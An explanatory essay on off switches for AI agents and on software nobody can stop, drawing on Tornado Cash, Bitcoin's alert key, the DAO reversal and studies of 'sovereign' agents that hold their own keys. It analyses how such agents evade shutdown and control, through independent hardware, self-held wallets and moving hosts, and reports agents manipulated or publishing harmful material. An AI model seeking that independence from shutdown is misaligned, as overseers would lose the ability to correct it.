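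The operators who use a skill have no comparable procedure, and they don't need one as long as ClawHub cannot disable their copies. If it could, the operator should get a message that names the skill, gives the reason and explains how to object. For an urgent threat, the message could arrive as the skill is stopped, and someone who wasn't involved in the decision could review it within a day or two. A maker may not know how to contact its users, so the agent would have to display the message, which it could do only if the switch left part of the agent running.

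Public logging would guard against secret orders. Geer worried that a court might order a special update to one person's phone to gather evidence. An agent could refuse any stop command that did not appear in a public log, so the maker could not target one critic without others being able to see. Operators find out anyway when their agents stop, which weakens the objection police might raise that criminals would read the log too.

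### People who depend on an agent

Stopping an agent can also hurt its owner. An email agent might stop halfway through a booking, and an agent that reminds an elderly person to take medicine might stop sending reminders. Mooney, in *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*, writes of the Firefox outage that for many users "the internet was broken", though most of them had lost only a few add-ons. A less disruptive switch would block the dangerous skill or the agent's network access, keep its data and let local reminders continue. This would work only if the attacker had not also taken control of those parts.

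Owners could also have the right to overrule the switch, like Geer's device that can refuse a command. Determined owners can already escape the switch by editing the code, but they may then lose every later warning, which an owner who overruled a single stop would still receive. Careless owners might overrule it without thinking, as some victims of the Russian router hackers clicked past their browser's certificate warning. Making the owner type the name of the blocked skill, and asking again after a week, would probably prevent most of that.

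## Software that no one can switch off

The owner of a home agent can stop it by unplugging the computer, even after deleting its off switch. Programs on a blockchain run on thousands of computers that belong to strangers, so unplugging one computer doesn't stop the program. A few developers have begun to run AI agents this way. People have much more experience with simpler blockchain programs, and that experience shows what governments, developers and users can do about software that nobody can stop alone.

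### How a program becomes unchangeable

A blockchain is a public record of transactions, and many independent computers keep identical copies of it. A smart contract is a program stored in that record. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for such programs, a user sends a request to the contract's address and pays a fee. The network's computers run the program and agree on the result. If one computer's owner altered its copy of the program, the other computers would reject its results.

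Developers can write a smart contract that somebody can update later. They can also permanently give up the power to update it, as Judge Willett (2024) explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the leading American ruling on such contracts. After that, nobody can fix the contract's flaws.

### Tornado Cash

Ethereum's record is public, so anyone who connects an address to a person can see that person's payments. Tornado Cash, which its developers put on Ethereum in 2019, makes payments harder to trace by mixing many people's money. For example, someone can deposit 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) in a pool for that amount, receive a password, and later use it to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. An observer guessing which deposit belongs to the withdrawal has a one in five chance of being right if five people have made deposits, and a one in 1,000 chance if 1,000 people have.

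Paying the withdrawal fee from an old account would reveal its connection to the new address. Third parties called relayers therefore pay the fee and subtract it, plus a commission, from the withdrawal. With a fee of 1 ether and a commission of 2, the new address receives 97 ether from a withdrawal of 100.

In 2020, the developers gave up control of the pools in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and at least twenty contracts became permanently unchangeable. They then created a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose token holders vote on its decisions. The DAO can change optional features but not the pools.

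One Tornado Cash user wanted to donate to Ukraine without becoming a target for Russian hackers, and another had learned that someone had linked his cryptocurrency to his home address. But North Korean hackers, who had stolen nearly $1 billion in cryptocurrency, also used the service to launder money. Willett reports that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixing services in 2022 was tied to laundering.

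### The sanctions and the appeals ruling

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash's website and 37 of its contracts, which prohibited Americans from dealing with them. Six users sued, and on November 26, 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers.

The law lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because, as BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* explains, nobody can control them or exclude other people from using them. Willett called the government's concern about money laundering legitimate, but said that updating a law from the 1970s was up to Congress. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on March 21, 2025.

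The ruling may not protect many other projects. BCLP notes that the groups behind them often keep some control, in which case the court's reasoning would not seem to apply. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation that requires the contracts of certain DAOs to be upgradeable, and warns that an upgrade mechanism could expose them to sanctions. Developers who can still fix a flaw may therefore be worse off legally than those who give up that ability, which is a bad incentive for security.

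### What the state could still reach

The contracts kept running throughout, but most people used them with the help of companies and individuals whom governments could reach.

| Target | What happened | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Dutch and American courts convicted two of them | The contracts |
| Website | It went offline after the sanctions | Anyone could publish a copy |
| Code host | GitHub suspended the project's accounts | Other copies of the code |
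| Currency issuer | Circle froze about $75,000 of its digital dollars at listed addresses | Ether, which has no issuer to freeze it |
| Block relays | Many left out transactions with listed addresses | Other relays included them |

In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers, to more than five years in prison. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could try him again on those.

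Storm's supporters argued that he was being punished for writing code that other people misused. Prosecutors replied that he had helped run a business, including the website that most customers used. Giving up control of the pools protected the contracts from sanctions, but prosecutors still charged the developers.

*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses the case to distinguish two problems. In an "accountability gap", nobody can find a responsible person, as with MJ Rathbun before its operator came forward. In an "incapacitation gap", the authorities find the person but cannot change the system through them. Hu and Rong write that Pertsev's imprisonment did not affect how Tornado Cash operated.

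That is true of the code but misleading about the service. Hu and Rong themselves cite research showing that the sanctions sharply reduced the amount of money passing through Tornado Cash, because intermediaries obeyed them. A mixer also provides less privacy when fewer people use it. If the number of depositors in a pool falls from 1,000 to 50, an observer's chance of correctly guessing who made a withdrawal rises from 0.1% to 2%. The government could not stop the program, but it could make it less useful, including to people with good reasons for using it.

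The refusals by block relays had less effect. These services pass prepared blocks, the batches in which Ethereum records transactions, to the computers that add them to the ledger. In November 2022, relays that left out sanctioned addresses supplied more than 70% of new blocks at one point. A new block appears every 12 seconds, so if a share *c* of blocks leaves out a transaction, its average wait is

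12 / (1 − *c*) seconds

| Share of blocks that leave it out | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12 seconds |
| 75% | 48 seconds |
| 99% | 20 minutes |

To stop a transaction, nearly all block producers would have to leave it out, or a large majority would have to reject every block that contained it. If only some refuse it, the transaction will usually still go through. MJ Rathbun's known activity, by contrast, depended on a single GitHub account.

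### Why Bitcoin's developers gave up a key

Bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, once had something close to a central switch. In August 2010, someone used a flaw to create about 184 billion bitcoins, although the total is never supposed to exceed 21 million. Bitcoin's anonymous founder, Satoshi Nakamoto, then hastily added an alert system, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Alert system*. Anyone with the secret key could show a message in every copy of the software. The developer Gregory Maxwell (2016) recalls in *Completing the retirement of the alert system* that in very early versions, an alert could also make the software stop transacting.

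All the key holders had the same key, so nobody could tell which of them had sent a message. One could send a false alert and let another take the blame. Nobody could take the key back from a developer who had left, either. Maxwell thought outsiders probably had it already, because a developer had given it to the exchange Mt. Gox. Hackers later broke into the exchange, and Japanese police took its chief executive's equipment.

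The key also gave people the wrong idea about who was in charge. An employee of one company wanted "the developers" to use the alert system to change the difficulty of adding new blocks. Maxwell considered this abhorrent, since the developers were not supposed to run the network. Dividing the key among several holders would have made it harder to steal, but would not have addressed this objection.

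The developers removed the alert system from new versions and sent a final alert saying that the key was compromised. They then published the key on July 2, 2018 (Bishop (2018), in *Alert key disclosure*). Anyone could then sign an alert, so a signature no longer showed that an alert came from the developers, and nobody could use the key to impersonate them.

*Alert Key and Alert System Vulnerabilities Disclosure* explains that the developers delayed publishing the alert key after finding several flaws in the old code. Someone with the key could send enough alerts to crash a computer still running that code. The final alert was meant to block all later ones, but an attacker could cancel it. By the time the developers published the key, fewer than 4% of the computers on the network were still vulnerable.

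In September 2018, within three months of losing the alert system, the developers learned of another flaw that could have let someone create bitcoins from nothing. They contacted large users directly and at first told the public only that the flaw could crash computers, which was a less serious effect. An alert would have reached more operators of old versions, although attackers would also have learned that there was a flaw to look for.

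### How Ethereum's users reversed a theft

In 2016, an investment fund called The DAO collected about $150 million worth of ether in a smart contract. On June 17, an attacker exploited a flaw that let them withdraw money repeatedly before the contract updated their balance. They took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, but the contract's rules prevented them from spending it for about four weeks.

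Developers used that time to write a new version of Ethereum's software. It left the record of past transactions intact but moved the stolen ether to a contract where the investors could reclaim it. Nobody could force the people who ran Ethereum's computers to install this version. Most did so on July 20, but a minority kept the old ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

Supporters of the reversal argued that taking the ether was theft even if the code allowed it. The ether was still frozen, so returning it would not take anything from someone who had since accepted it in good faith. They also worried about letting a thief keep a substantial share of the currency. An informal vote, weighted by how much ether each voter held, was about 87% in favour of the change, but the holders of most ether did not vote.

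Opponents replied that people had invested on the understanding that contracts would run as written. They also worried that users who rescued a fund with many influential investors might not do the same for someone poorer, and that governments could demand other changes once they saw that users could rewrite balances. The worry about unequal treatment has some support. In 2017, someone accidentally froze more than 500,000 ether belonging to users of the Parity wallet, and a proposal to restore it failed.

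The reversal shows that "unchangeable" means only that no individual can change the software. Ethereum's users could together alter the Tornado Cash pools if enough of them installed new software, but they would have to agree that this was worth splitting the currency again. That is unlikely, since many of them consider the service legitimate.

The Ethereum case also shows that thousands of independent operators can update quickly when they have a strong reason to. Anyone who kept the old software ended up with a different ledger from most other users. An outdated OpenClaw agent, however, keeps sorting email as before, so its operator has no comparable reason to hurry.

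### Agents with their own wallets and keys

In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) investigated why anyone would want to give up control of an AI agent. They interviewed eight people with experience deploying agents on blockchains and similar systems, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analysed recordings of eight talks and panels at a 2025 Ethereum conference. One researcher sorted the material into themes, and the others reviewed the results.

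The main motive was distrust of people. Someone who buys a new digital token may fear that its creator will suddenly sell everything and disappear. If an agent holds the only keys, the creator can't do this. One interviewee said that AIs would not trick people the way humans do.

The interviews give reasons to doubt this. Attackers flooded one agent's social media feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent believed it owned the token. On another interviewee's app, agents published material that broke the community's norms, and nobody could delete it. Sealing an agent off from its creator prevents one kind of dishonesty, but it also shuts out the person most likely to correct the agent's mistakes.

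The study cannot show how common these views are, because its sample was small and many interviewees were referred by others, so they may think alike. Most also work for companies that build or use this technology, which makes their doubts about it more telling. Several thought the agents were much less independent than their reputation suggests. One said that most agents would collapse without their data feeds or access to outside services, and another pointed out that the AI models do not run on the blockchain.

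In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong use "sovereignty" to mean that no single party can stop an agent. They argue that it comes in degrees, depending on "infrastructural hardness", or how strongly the systems underneath the agent resist interruption. An agent is harder to stop if many independent machines can run it, if it alone holds its keys, if nobody can change its code and if it can pay its own bills. The model's intelligence doesn't matter, so a very simple program on a blockchain may be almost impossible to stop, while a brilliant agent on a rented cloud server is easy to stop.

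Three agents differ in how independent they are. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, depended on an account that X (formerly Twitter) could suspend. Freysa controlled a pot of prize money that people could win only by persuading the agent to hand it over, and it was independent only in that decision. The agents on Spore.fun come closest to full independence because their keys are in sealed hardware, they issue their own tokens, and they can create new agents.

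Even Spore.fun has a kind of off switch. A developer told Hu and colleagues that the server stops running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. This is compatible with Hu and Rong's statement that the developers cannot terminate an agent, as long as the rule was fixed before launch and the developers cannot trigger it. But the rule responds to an agent's popularity, not the harm it does, so a fraudulent agent with enthusiastic investors would keep running.

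Most agents that hold their own keys still need things that other people supply.

| What the agent needs | Who can withdraw it | Limit of this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The model's provider | The agent may be able to use an open-weight model |
| Social media account | The platform | The agent keeps its money |
| Sealed hardware | The chip maker, by no longer vouching for the chips | Other customers rely on the same chips |
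| Server | The server's owner | Another owner may accept the agent's payment |
| Income | Investors and customers | The agent may have savings |
| Blockchain | Most of the network, acting together | Everyone else's transactions are at stake |

Hardware makers may have some power over an agent that runs on a sealed chip. Users trust the chip because its maker certifies that it is genuine, and the maker can withdraw that certification. The seal is also imperfect. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to certain servers could extract secrets from their protected hardware using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An agent's host might therefore be able to steal its keys, which would end the agent's independence but give the host control of its money.

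Hu and Rong argue in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that alternatives need only exist and become cheaper, because an agent can move when someone pressures its current host. This is a fair warning about the future, but a move works only if the new host can supply everything the agent needs, and somebody may have to arrange it. Authorities could also coordinate, for example by asking the model provider, the platform and the server's owner to act on the same day.

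### Governing by protocol

Hu and Rong propose building rules into the systems that agents depend on, in addition to giving orders to people. They compare this to a barrier in the middle of a road, which works whether or not drivers know the law. For example, where a law might fine the operator of an unregistered agent, a network's protocol (the technical rules its computers follow) could make the agent's payments fail.

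ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum, provides public registries of agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work. A second draft standard, ERC-8183, governs payment for jobs. The customer puts money into a smart contract, which releases it only after an evaluator confirms the result of the agent's work. An optional addition can prevent a job from starting if the agent's reputation is too low.

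These rules could work without anyone knowing who runs an agent, but they cover less than Hu and Rong imply. ERC-8004, which they say makes unidentified action impossible, would do so only within services that require registration, and an agent could still transact elsewhere. An agent could also shed a bad reputation by registering again, unless registration is costly or newcomers have few privileges. The payment standard depends on an honest evaluator.

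Hu and Rong acknowledge that protocol rules can become a form of unaccountable power. They set four conditions for acceptable rules, and the earlier cases show that these are hard to meet.

The people who write the rules need legitimate authority to do so. Votes by token holders are a weak basis for that authority, because wealthy holders have more votes and few people take part. For example, most holders of Tornado Cash's token never completed the steps needed to vote. The victims of a harmful agent may hold no tokens, so they would have no say in rules meant to protect them.

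Contestability means that people can challenge and change bad rules, for example through upgrades or expiry dates. The Tornado Cash pools are not contestable, since not even their creators can correct a mistake. Ethereum's reversal did better, because users could argue about the change and those who lost the argument could keep using the old ledger. But splitting a ledger settles a dispute only for people who can choose a side. It would not help someone whose savings an agent had stolen on the ledger whose users refused to reverse the theft.

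To be transparent, designers would have to explain in ordinary language what the rules do and what they sacrifice. Publishing the code isn't enough, since investors in The DAO could read its contract, yet most missed the flaw.

Non-domination means that nobody can use the rules to exercise arbitrary power over others. Bitcoin's developers came closest to this when they gave up a key that any one holder could have abused. Non-domination is hard to reconcile with contestability, because somebody must be able to change a bad rule, and that person could also change a good one. A public waiting period before each change would help by giving users time to object or leave, but in an emergency it would also give attackers more time.

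Waiting periods may be more useful when they apply to an agent's actions. The four-week hold in The DAO's contract gave people time to discuss the theft and recover the money without giving anyone a permanent power to seize funds. A network could hold unusually large payments from agents for a day, so that a victim or a court could ask for a longer delay. Somebody would have to decide on those requests, and legitimate customers would have to accept slower payments.

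Agents could avoid such rules by moving to a more permissive blockchain. Hu and Rong think solving this problem would be easier than finding anonymous operators, because relatively few people design blockchains, maintain their software or make sealed chips. Governments could therefore ask those people to adopt common rules. But a government that wanted to silence its critics' agents could approach the same people, and a chip maker would find it much harder to refuse than the thousands of strangers who run Ethereum's computers would.
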